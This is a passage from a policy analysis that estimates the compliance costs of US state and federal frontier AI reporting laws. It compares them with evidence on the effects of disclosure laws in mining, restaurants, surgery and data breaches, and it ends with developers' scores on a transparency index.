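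Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's working time. That is the lowest figure the official range allows. The same total would be 1,000 hours each for five companies, or 5,000 hours for a single company. The notice also said that virtually every model then in use fell below the thresholds, so the right number of companies might well have been closer to five than to 15.

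Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, then asked three language models to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart took the exercise, which also covered two California privacy rules, as a sign that official projections may be too optimistic. The privacy estimates give this some support, since California's economists had allowed 120 hours for a company's first risk assessment, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580.

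The results for the Commerce rule don't show the same pattern. Two of the three guesses are within about 16% of 333 hours, one below and one above. Compared with 1,000 hours, the figure for five companies, two guesses are far lower and Claude's is slightly higher. The guesses are for a first year, when staff have to set up a reusable process, whereas the official figure is for every year. Language models playing compliance officers also have no timesheets to consult. The companies that filled in the 2024 survey knew how long it took, so asking them would have been more informative.

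According to Rinehart, three trade groups (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) told the department that the official estimate of 5,000 hours significantly understated the burden of quarterly reporting. Their members would have had to do the work, so the groups may have known something that officials didn't, but they also had reason to make the rule look expensive. Rinehart reports no alternative estimate from any of them.

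Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told the trade publication PYMNTS that companies could face costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. It is unclear whether this range is for each company or for all of them together. Divided by the official total of 5,000 hours, it comes to $114 to $163 an hour, a believable professional wage, so it may just be that total converted to dollars. If Wan meant each company, the lower figure would pay for more than 5,600 hours of a lawyer's time at about $100 an hour. Pundi X is not a frontier developer and had no direct experience of the survey.

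Official burden estimates have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 such estimates, 76 of which did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Many agencies relied on an analyst's judgement, and almost none checked the estimate once collection was under way. These findings are a good reason to distrust the figure of 5,000, but not to assume that the true figure is higher, because GAO found errors in both directions.

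### What the hours would cost

Converting reporting hours into a cost requires an hourly wage. The economists who assessed California's privacy rules used $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. The lawyers' rate is a cautious choice for routine paperwork, but it is too low for some of the people a frontier developer would need. Researchers who specialise in attacking AI models earn several times as much, and answering questions takes them away from research that the company may value above their salary. A deliberately high rate of $1,000 an hour leaves room for overheads and lost research.

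The table applies the two rates to three estimates of hours. The percentages are shares of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California counts a developer as large.

| Hours a year | At $100.61 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (official total, 15 companies) | $33,500 (0.007%) | $333,000 (0.07%) |
| 1,000 (official total, five companies) | $100,600 (0.02%) | $1 million (0.2%) |
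| 1,140 (highest language-model guess) | $114,700 (0.02%) | $1.14 million (0.23%) |

The highest figure in the table is 34 times the lowest but still less than 0.25% of revenue. At $1,000 an hour, a company of this size would have to spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting for the cost to reach 1% of revenue. Commerce expected the whole industry to spend that many hours a year.

These estimates are for a federal survey that never became permanent, and state law has different requirements. California requires a report with each new model, so a company that releases models often would write more under that law than it would have for the Commerce Department. Even so, California's paperwork would have to take many times as long as the federal survey to become a serious expense for a large developer.

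The total is also low because few companies have to report. At the lawyers' rate, Commerce's 5,000 hours would have cost the industry about $503,000 a year. California's privacy economists expected a risk assessment to take each business only 120 hours, at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. But if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the first-year cost would be $354 million. Warnings that AI regulation could cost billions are generally about rules that broad, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of laws that apply to a dozen developers.

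### An estimate that includes testing

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of both testing and paperwork under Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft AI Act, which the organisation considered the most demanding version under negotiation. The draft required developers to involve outside experts in evaluating models, produce extensive documentation, and set up a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures for ensuring compliance. The organisation published the analysis in December, while negotiators were settling the Act's final text, and used it to argue for stricter rules than those under discussion. The final Act differs from the Parliament's draft, so the estimates are only a rough guide to what developers pay in Europe now.

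The calculation covers only incremental cost. For internal testing, it assumes that a developer adds five full-time staff to any existing red team for three months. Three are legal or operations staff paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers paid €424,906, the highest advertised salary the analysts found. It also assumes that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

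The cost estimate for external testing includes $3,000 per expert-day, with ten expert-days for each month of evaluation, a flat fee of €30,000, and the time of the developer's staff who support the evaluators. A model that fails must be evaluated again, which the analysts expected for 10% of models trained with 10^24 operations and 90% of those trained with 10^26. For documentation and quality management, they started from the European Commission's 2021 figures and arrived at €360,000 for a model of any size.

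| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Total investment in the model | €61 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance as a share of investment (as published) | 1.34% | 0.07% |

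Testing makes up three-quarters of the total for the larger model, so a law that only required developers to report what they already knew would cost much less. The estimate leaves out the cost of improving security, although Article 28b also required an appropriate level of cybersecurity. A developer that had to rebuild its security could easily spend more on that than on everything in the table.

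The percentages look small partly because the analysts counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware as an investment in a single model, even though a company can use the same chips for the next one. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. €1.41 million is about 1.5% of that, some 20 times the published share. The investment figure is more relevant to whether a newcomer can afford to enter the industry, while the training cost is more relevant to whether an established company will train another model. A cost of 1.5% would seldom change either decision.

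The estimate is also per model, so a developer that released six of the larger models in a year would pay up to €8.5 million. It could presumably use one quality management system for all six, which would make the total rather lower.

### What the states spend, and who pays

The fiscal analyses of SB 53 cover only the state's own spending, not developers' costs. In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which still included audits and had the Attorney General receive incident reports.

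After the bill passed, the governor requested similar amounts in the budget. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice in the first year, falling to $2.1 million, and two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services. The Office's funding pays for the systems that receive incident reports and confidential summaries. After the first year, California taxpayers would pay about $2.7 million a year in total, over five times what the federal survey's 5,000 hours would have cost companies at the lawyers' rate.

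New York's amended RAISE Act requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of the running costs of the new oversight office, according to DWT. If that office cost as much as California's programme and six companies split the cost equally, each would owe about $450,000 a year, many times the $33,500 in the lowest estimate for writing reports. New York's office may well cost more, because it can also write rules.

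Reporting laws cost little partly because they give officials few duties. A regulator with the power to intervene costs more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analyzed a proposed ballot initiative to create a commission that would certify frontier companies each year and could delay increases in their models' capabilities. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars annually, with the companies paying most of this through fees, assessments and penalties. The annual assessment alone could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue from California.

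### Smaller and open-weight developers

Much of the work of reporting is the same for large and small companies. A cost of $1.14 million is 0.23% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 11.4% for one with $10 million. Such fixed costs can favour large companies over potential new competitors.

The reporting laws avoid most of this problem through their thresholds. The Commerce Department certified that its rule would not significantly affect small businesses, defined in this industry as companies with at most $47 million in revenue, because they could not afford enough computing power to be covered. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million while considering SB 53. Frontier developers below that threshold have very short transparency reports, so their main burden is reporting incidents.

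A young company with large investments and hardly any sales could train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Comparing such a company's reporting costs with its revenue would be misleading. If it spends $100 million on one training run, $1.14 million of paperwork adds only about 1%, and SB 53 would require it to spend far less.

Large developers that publish their weights are in a similar position, but most of those who host or build on their models fall outside the laws. DWT notes that hosting or building on someone else's model does not by itself make a company a frontier developer in New York. The developer may find the cost of reporting harder to recover because it gives the model away. Incidents are also harder to detect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, but one that has released the weights would have to search for news of accidents on computers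 it does not control. Reporting the incidents it learns about costs little, but a requirement to look for them would be expensive and perhaps impossible to meet.

The Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing the compute threshold with one based on performance, so that the rules would reach the most capable models and spare harmless ones. This would track danger more closely, but it could raise costs for small developers. A company can count its computing operations at almost no expense, but under a performance threshold it would have to test a model to learn whether the law applies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* observes that current tests of whether a model helps people make weapons rely heavily on human experts, which a large firm could afford but a smaller one might not.

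### Overlapping laws

The estimates so far assume that a developer must comply with only one law. By October 2026 there were three state laws, including Illinois's frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that sells in Europe must also comply with the EU's AI Act.

A second reporting law adds less cost if one document can satisfy both laws. If reporting under one law costs $1.14 million and each additional law adds 20% of that amount, complying with ten laws costs about $3.2 million. If each law requires separate documents, the total is $11.4 million, or 2.3% of $500 million in revenue.

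The American laws are now much nearer to the first case. New York rewrote its act to match California's, with the same compute threshold, nearly the same transparency report and the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer can prepare one framework for both states. Where the laws still differ, developers can mostly comply by following the stricter rule. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Illinois's audits are a larger addition. If they cost about as much as The Future Society's external evaluation of a large model, they would add about €410,000.

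The states have also tried to keep future federal rules from duplicating their own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. This helps only once such standards exist. In New York, a developer that takes this route must still send the state a copy of each incident report, and it violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard.

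The laws could also diverge again, because New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the amended act and could require forms or details that California doesn't. No California agency has that power under SB 53. Federal opposition adds another expense, since companies have to prepare for rules that a court may strike down. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

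### Cheaper computing

A compute threshold exempts small companies only as long as computing is expensive. Suppose the price of a given amount of training compute halves every two years. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2023 would then cost $12.5 million by 2029. If reporting still cost $1.14 million, it would rise from about 1% to 9% of the training cost, and many more companies could cross the threshold. The industry's total reporting cost would grow with the number of companies that did.

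Legislators can prevent this by raising the compute threshold or adding a second threshold in dollars. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. SB 53's revenue threshold similarly limits who has its fuller duties, but the basic duties depend on compute alone. Only the legislature can change that, because amendments removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust who is covered, and the Department of Technology can only make recommendations. Commerce had planned to update its thresholds itself, partly for this reason.

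### Automated compliance

AI may also make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, written by two people who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, predicts that AI agents will take over many of the tasks that reporting laws involve. An agent could run standard safety tests, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law, draft transparency reports and correspond with regulators. It could not guard a data centre, replace human testers where a law requires them, or shorten a fixed waiting period.

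Automating report writing would save large developers little money because they already spend little on it. Automation would help more with testing, which makes up most of The Future Society's estimate, and with reporting at smaller companies that cannot spread a fixed cost over large sales. Making reports too easy to produce is also risky, because a summary that an AI agent drafts and nobody reads would not prompt the company to review itself.

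*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once officials determined that a tool could do the compliance work accurately and at an acceptable price. In the paper's example, the tool must judge whether a model falls under the law for no more than $10,000 a model, with error rates of no more than 1%. The trigger would cap the cost for companies of every size, but if models became dangerous before the tool was ready, companies would have no duty to report when officials most needed the information. There is not much reason to accept that risk for the basic reports that California requires, which already cost so little. A trigger makes more sense for expensive tests that legislators might one day require of small developers.

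## What disclosure laws in other industries achieved

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether it prevents accidents or thefts. Companies in other industries have had to disclose safety information for decades, and economists have measured the effects. The more convincing studies find that disclosure reduced harm by roughly 5% to 15%, in one case at a substantial cost to the companies. A later check did not support the most famous result, a 20% fall in food poisoning.

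### How to isolate the effect of a law

Injuries often fall after legislators pass a disclosure law, but they might have fallen anyway. Legislators tend to act after a disaster, when companies are already taking more care. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, in which a law applies to some companies but not to similar ones.

Suppose a law makes some mines publish their safety records. Injuries there fall from 20 to 15 per thousand workers, while at mines the law doesn't cover they fall from 20 to 18. Injuries at the first group would probably have fallen by two per thousand without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining drop of three per thousand. Economists call this a difference-in-differences calculation.

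The calculation assumes that injuries would have fallen equally in both groups without the law. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether injuries changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, applying the same calculation to places where no law changed. If they find an effect there, something other than the law is responsible for it.

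### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of listed companies, to include their safety records in those reports. The requirement doesn't apply to other mine owners.

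The law covered 151 companies. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used records from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines whose owners had to disclose with 23,533 whose owners did not. Safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others. Serious injuries, meaning those that killed someone, caused permanent disability or kept a worker off work for at least a week, fell by 13%, or about one a year for every 500 full-time workers.

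These results are striking because the safety records were already public. The government's mine-safety agency had posted them online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But an outsider had to work out which parent company owned each mine and then add up each company's records. The new law put the totals in documents that investors read and that top managers must certify.

Investors seem to have reacted to these disclosures. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% over two days, though this estimate is only weakly statistically significant. Earlier, when such findings appeared only on the inspection agency's website, share prices did not measurably move.

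The study's main weakness is that the law followed a disaster. Listed companies may be more sensitive to public anger than private ones, and might have improved more even without the law. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at a 2006 law that also followed a mining disaster but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded alike that time, which is reassuring, although it is only one comparison. Inspectors might also have become reluctant to record violations that would appear in financial reports. However, serious injuries are hard to hide, and minor violations, which companies did not have to report, fell too.

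As safety improved at the disclosing coal mines, output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to other coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The SEC had expected compliance to cost little because owners could copy the information from the mine safety agency's website. Estimates of paperwork hours, like those made for AI reporting, would have missed nearly all of this cost because it came from changes in how the mines operated.

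The study's figures imply that the mines spent roughly $1.8 million in extra labour for each serious injury avoided. This uses the $25 hourly wage that Christensen and colleagues assume, and it supposes that the injury estimate for all mines also holds for coal mines. Whether the spending was worthwhile depends heavily on how many of those injuries would have been deaths. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* gives some reason to doubt that it was. It finds that after a mining disaster, other mines in the same state became safer but less productive, and that the lost production was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety. Those mines were reacting to a disaster, so the ratio may not apply to disclosure.

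Investors may have played a similar part in pollution reporting. Companies whose toxic releases exceed a threshold must report the type and quantity to the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) summarises two studies from the 1990s. One found that share prices fell by 0.3% on the day of the first disclosure, a loss of $4.1 million per company. The other found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions most. This is weaker evidence than the mine study because it compares reporting companies only with one another. Companies with unexpectedly high figures may also have had the most pollution that they could cut cheaply.

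### Restaurant grades and hospital report cards

Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in January 1998. Five years later, the economists Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, diners had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that in 61% of the policy debates it identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

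Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered only 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records back to 1983 and forward to 2009, and found that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the original data began. Admissions peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. The outbreak had not affected Northern California, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the decline look like a benefit of grading.

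In a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, and found the same apparent effect. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the statistical model.

Jin and Leslie replied that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the region. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) argue that this is implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the estimated effect appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants. Investigators had traced the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch, and reforms to egg production better explain the fall in illness across the region.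 Jin and Leslie accept that one of their original assumptions may not hold.

Restaurant grades may still work. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' choices, so restaurants may well have become cleaner. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study with a more favourable result. But grades can also mislead. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

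Hospital report cards show how a published measure can do harm. Some American states began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Dranove and others concluded that the report cards left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated.

A surgeon who operates on 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and ten who each have a 20% risk has an expected death rate of 2.9%. The surgeon can cut that rate to 1% by turning away the ten sickest, without operating any better, but the patients who most need surgery then lose their surgeon. Statisticians can adjust death rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon may see risks that the adjustment leaves out. An AI developer could similarly improve its published results by avoiding the tests on which it expects its model to do badly.

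### Laws that make companies admit to data breaches

Every US state requires organisations to notify people when someone steals their personal data. These laws resemble AI incident reporting more closely than restaurant grades do. They could help people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and could lead companies to invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying people.

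States adopted data breach notification laws at different times, which gave Romanosky and colleagues a natural experiment. They compared identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission across all 50 states from 2002 to 2009, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They estimated an average reduction of 6.1% in the published version and 5.7% (plausible range 1.7% to 9.8%) in an earlier one. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported only 2% from a draft with fewer years of data. All three estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

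Victims' reports are also an imperfect measure, because many victims never report the crime and most who do cannot say how the thief got their data. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that the effect may be small partly because people ignore the warnings. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) looked separately at the provisions that states added over about 20 years. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari compared identity-theft rates after adoption with those of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose earlier rates had closely tracked that state's.

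| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Law sets a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| People affected can sue | −3.4% |
| Company must notify even if it judges the risk of harm to be low | +4.9% |

The largest of these reductions came from notifying a regulator, which can investigate and recover money for victims. That supports sending AI incident reports to officials, and the result for deadlines supports setting a deadline for those reports. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People who receive many needless warnings may stop reading them, which would be a reason to define incidents narrowly. Kesari cautions that the method cannot identify the mechanism, that the data cover few years before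 some laws, and that reported crimes are only a fraction of all crimes. States also often adopt several provisions together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

A third study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), by Greenwood and Vaaler, conflicts with both. It finds no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later fall in the misuse of data. It describes these results as "precisely estimated nulls". Better reporting could mask a real fall in the number of breaches, because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, many breaches enter the statistics only because a law forces companies to disclose them. The finding on misuse does not have this problem, and conflicts more directly with the other two studies.

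### Whether customers punish a breach

Breach laws give companies a strong reason to invest in security only if disclosure costs them something. In September 2014, a journalist revealed that hackers had broken into the payment systems of Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain. The company later estimated that the hackers had stolen 56 million card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for lost sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared 188 stores with a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles to 114 without one, reasoning that angry customers could easily switch only where a rival was nearby.

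They found no sign that customers left. The sales estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that includes a fall of more than 15%. The count of store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The data cover only debit-card purchases through one bank, and customers shopping for timber may care less about security than customers choosing an AI provider for confidential work.

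Hydari and colleagues also review research on how hackers and companies use security information. One study found that security spending was followed by fewer breaches at less digital organisations but more at highly digital ones, where sophisticated hackers apparently took the spending as a sign of valuable targets. Another found that companies improved their security after learning of their own weaknesses. Both findings support telling a developer privately about a flaw in how it protects its model weights, rather than announcing the flaw publicly.

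### Two rules from the securities regulator

In July 2023, the SEC adopted the rule that most resembles public security reporting for AI. It requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They may leave out technical details that would hamper their response to the incident. They must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk. These disclosures are public, whereas the federal law on incidents at critical infrastructure requires operators to report to the government.

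The mine-safety law uses the same SEC form and four-day deadline as the cyber rule, but has no materiality test. A mine owner cannot withhold an imminent-danger order by arguing that investors wouldn't care about it. An AI developer applying the cyber rule could reasonably decide that a theft of weights was immaterial if it expected to keep its customers, even if the thief was a terrorist group. A rule for weight theft therefore needs a trigger based on danger to the public. The cyber rule may also put little pressure on companies. In an earlier study that Romanosky and colleagues cite, share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and the fall was short-lived.

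Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* also discusses the Dodd-Frank Act's rule on conflict minerals. Companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must try to find out whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining, and report what they learn. The SEC predicted in 2012 that the rule would initially cost $3 billion to $4 billion. A survey led by Tulane University later put the first year's cost at about $710 million.

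The SEC had expected the rule to affect about 6,000 companies, but only about 1,300 filed reports. Its estimate of the cost per company was much closer, at roughly $500,000 to $670,000 compared with about $550,000 in the survey. The Commerce Department's range of zero to 15 frontier developers leaves similar uncertainty about how many companies would be affected, though far less money is at stake.

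Supporters credit the conflict minerals rule with helping to push armed groups out of some mines, while critics cite research linking the law to more violence and more infant deaths near mines that lost their buyers. A company can produce a clean report by buying its minerals elsewhere, whether or not this makes anyone in Congo safer. Surgeons can similarly improve their reported death rates by turning away sicker patients.

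### Reports that agencies never file

Disclosure laws also create duties for government. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services must summarise AI incidents for the legislature and the governor each year from 2027. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, studied reporting duties that fall on agencies, not companies. They used an AI tool to search 500 million words of state law and found about 47,000 required reports. About 3,800 of these are in California, where the number has grown by about 400% since 2000.

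About 30% of the recurring reports that California agencies owe the legislature may never have been filed. Ho, Karthik and colleagues estimated this by checking for filing dates in the state's database of these reports. The true share could be higher or lower, because an agency might have written a report without sending it to the office that runs the database, and the database doesn't list every required report.

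The figure is weak evidence of whether AI developers will comply, because an agency that misses a report risks at most an awkward hearing, while a large developer that breaks SB 53 risks a fine of up to $1 million. It is more relevant to later steps, such as the Office of Emergency Services' summary for legislators. If the office skips that summary, legislators won't learn what developers told it, however honestly the developers reported.

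Required reports may go unread. Maryland's agencies produced 1,503 reports in the 2023 fiscal year, totalling almost 42,000 pages. Ho, Karthik and colleagues estimate that reading them all would take one person between 3.5 and 14 weeks full-time. The state's legislature sits for 13 weeks a year. One California report on jet fuel takes 22 staff hours every quarter and gets about five downloads a year. A state technology plan takes 3,500 hours, but had more than 31,000 downloads in eight months. Staff at four Maryland agencies thought nearly 20% of their required reports should be dropped or merged.

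### What the successful laws have in common

Disclosure seems to work best when it gives readers a comparable measure, when some of those readers can act on it, and when the company cares how they respond.

| Law | Comparable measure | Readers | Why the company might care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Inspectors' violation counts | Investors, senior managers | Share price, embarrassment | Serious injuries down 13% |
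| Restaurant grades | Inspectors' scores | Diners at the door | Lost customers | Higher scores; no reliable fall in illness in Los Angeles |
| Surgery report cards | Death rates, imperfectly adjusted | Patients and their doctors | Lost patients | Hospitals avoided sick patients |
| Breach notices to consumers | None | People who mostly do nothing | Cost of notices, embarrassment | Identity theft down about 6%, or no change |
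| Breach notices to regulators | None | Officials who can investigate | Investigation and penalties | Identity theft down about 10% |

These conditions only roughly match the results. Los Angeles restaurant grades met all three, and *Full Disclosure*, the study of 18 transparency policies by Fung, Graham and Weil, treated them as a model, but their health benefit has not held up. Notices to regulators seem to have worked even though they contain no score. A comparable measure therefore matters mainly when readers are choosing between companies. An official can respond to a sufficiently detailed warning without knowing how the company ranks.

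AI developers' disclosures are hard to compare because developers mostly choose their own tests and danger thresholds, whereas federal inspectors count violations by the same rules at every mine. Legislators could make some facts about security comparable fairly easily, such as the date and result of the last break-in test by outsiders. The surgery example is a reason to also disclose the testers' budget and access, since otherwise the developer that gave its testers the least help would look the most secure.

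Disclosures from frontier AI developers are more likely to be read, because a few officials could keep up with a dozen companies. However, the regulators in Kesari's study could investigate breaches and seek compensation, while California's Office of Emergency Services cannot sue a developer or make it change its defences. The law would probably achieve more if the Office regularly passed serious reports to the Attorney General, who can sue.

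Developers have less reason than restaurants to fear their customers' reaction, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Investors could also apply pressure, as they seem to have done in mining, since some large developers, such as Google and Meta, are listed companies. But disclosure had only a small effect on mine owners' share prices, even though unsafe mines face fines and closure. If AI regulators cannot impose comparable losses, investors will have less reason to react to what developers disclose.

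### Why the effect on AI will be hard to measure

Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% fall in injuries because their data covered thousands of mines and many injuries. Even larger effects can go undetected when the harm is less common. Before designing a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect in the trial.

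The effect of a reporting law would be far harder to detect for AI catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and the law halves it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from 90% to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely without the law, so nobody could tell from the record whether the law had worked.

Researchers studying the AI laws also lack a good comparison group. The laws cover nearly every company that trains the largest models, and the few frontier developers below California's $500 million revenue threshold differ from the large ones in many ways besides their reporting duties. Staggered start dates won't help much either. New York's law takes effect a year after California's, but the same companies operate in both states and will probably follow one set of procedures. Kesari suspects that similar spillover weakened the measured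 effect of breach laws in states that adopted them late.

Researchers will have to study more common events that come before a catastrophe, such as how often outside testers manage to access model weights, how quickly developers fix the flaws they find, and whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks. These measures are useful only if they track the danger. In mining, researchers could check that injuries fell along with violations. In Los Angeles, restaurant inspection scores rose without a demonstrable fall in illness, and an AI developer could become better at passing security tests without making its weights much harder to steal.

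## Measurements of what AI developers disclose

Researchers cannot yet observe whether reporting laws prevent AI accidents, but they can measure what developers publish. Five large American developers scored about the same on the longest-running index in 2025 as in 2023, after scoring higher in 2024. Later studies find that developers often change their safety frameworks without identifying the changes, and that new laws on training data at first produced few or vague documents. No measurement so far shows a clear improvement after Europe's reporting duties took effect in August 2025 or California's in January 2026, though none could easily have detected one.

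### How researchers score disclosure

To build an index, researchers list the information a company could make public and set a rule for what counts as disclosing each item, or indicator. They read the company's documents, award points and let the company reply before they publish. For example, one indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by academics at American universities, is whether a developer discloses the measures it uses to prevent theft of its model weights. A developer that describes them gets one point. There are 100 indicators, so the maximum score is 100.

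*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven companies wrote their own reports addressing each indicator. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and this stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

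A company's score partly measures how much effort it puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25. A company can reveal things in a report that no outsider could find, but the companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general.

Researchers also have to decide which disclosures to count. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five indicators about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Two of the authors scored candidate indicators from 1 to 5 but had defined only the scores 1 and 5, and they describe the resulting rankings as indicative.

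A disclosure score does not show whether a developer's statements are true. A developer that describes strong controls around its model weights earns a point even if it never installed them. The score also does not show whether anyone is safer, since a developer can earn the same point by accurately describing weak controls. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which companies publish information that makes them look safe without making them safer, and recommends outside audits as one check.

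### Three editions of the transparency index

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in the researchers' methods explain much of both the rise and the fall.

In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies only on information its researchers could find in public. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, mainly because of this request.

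For 2025, the researchers rewrote the list of indicators, keeping nine unchanged, deriving 36 from old ones and adding 55 new ones. They also made several scoring rules stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also added four companies that had never taken part, which averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell six points, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell 17.

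The decline was larger among the companies that matter most for reporting laws. Five large American developers appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the five | 38 | 50 | 38 |

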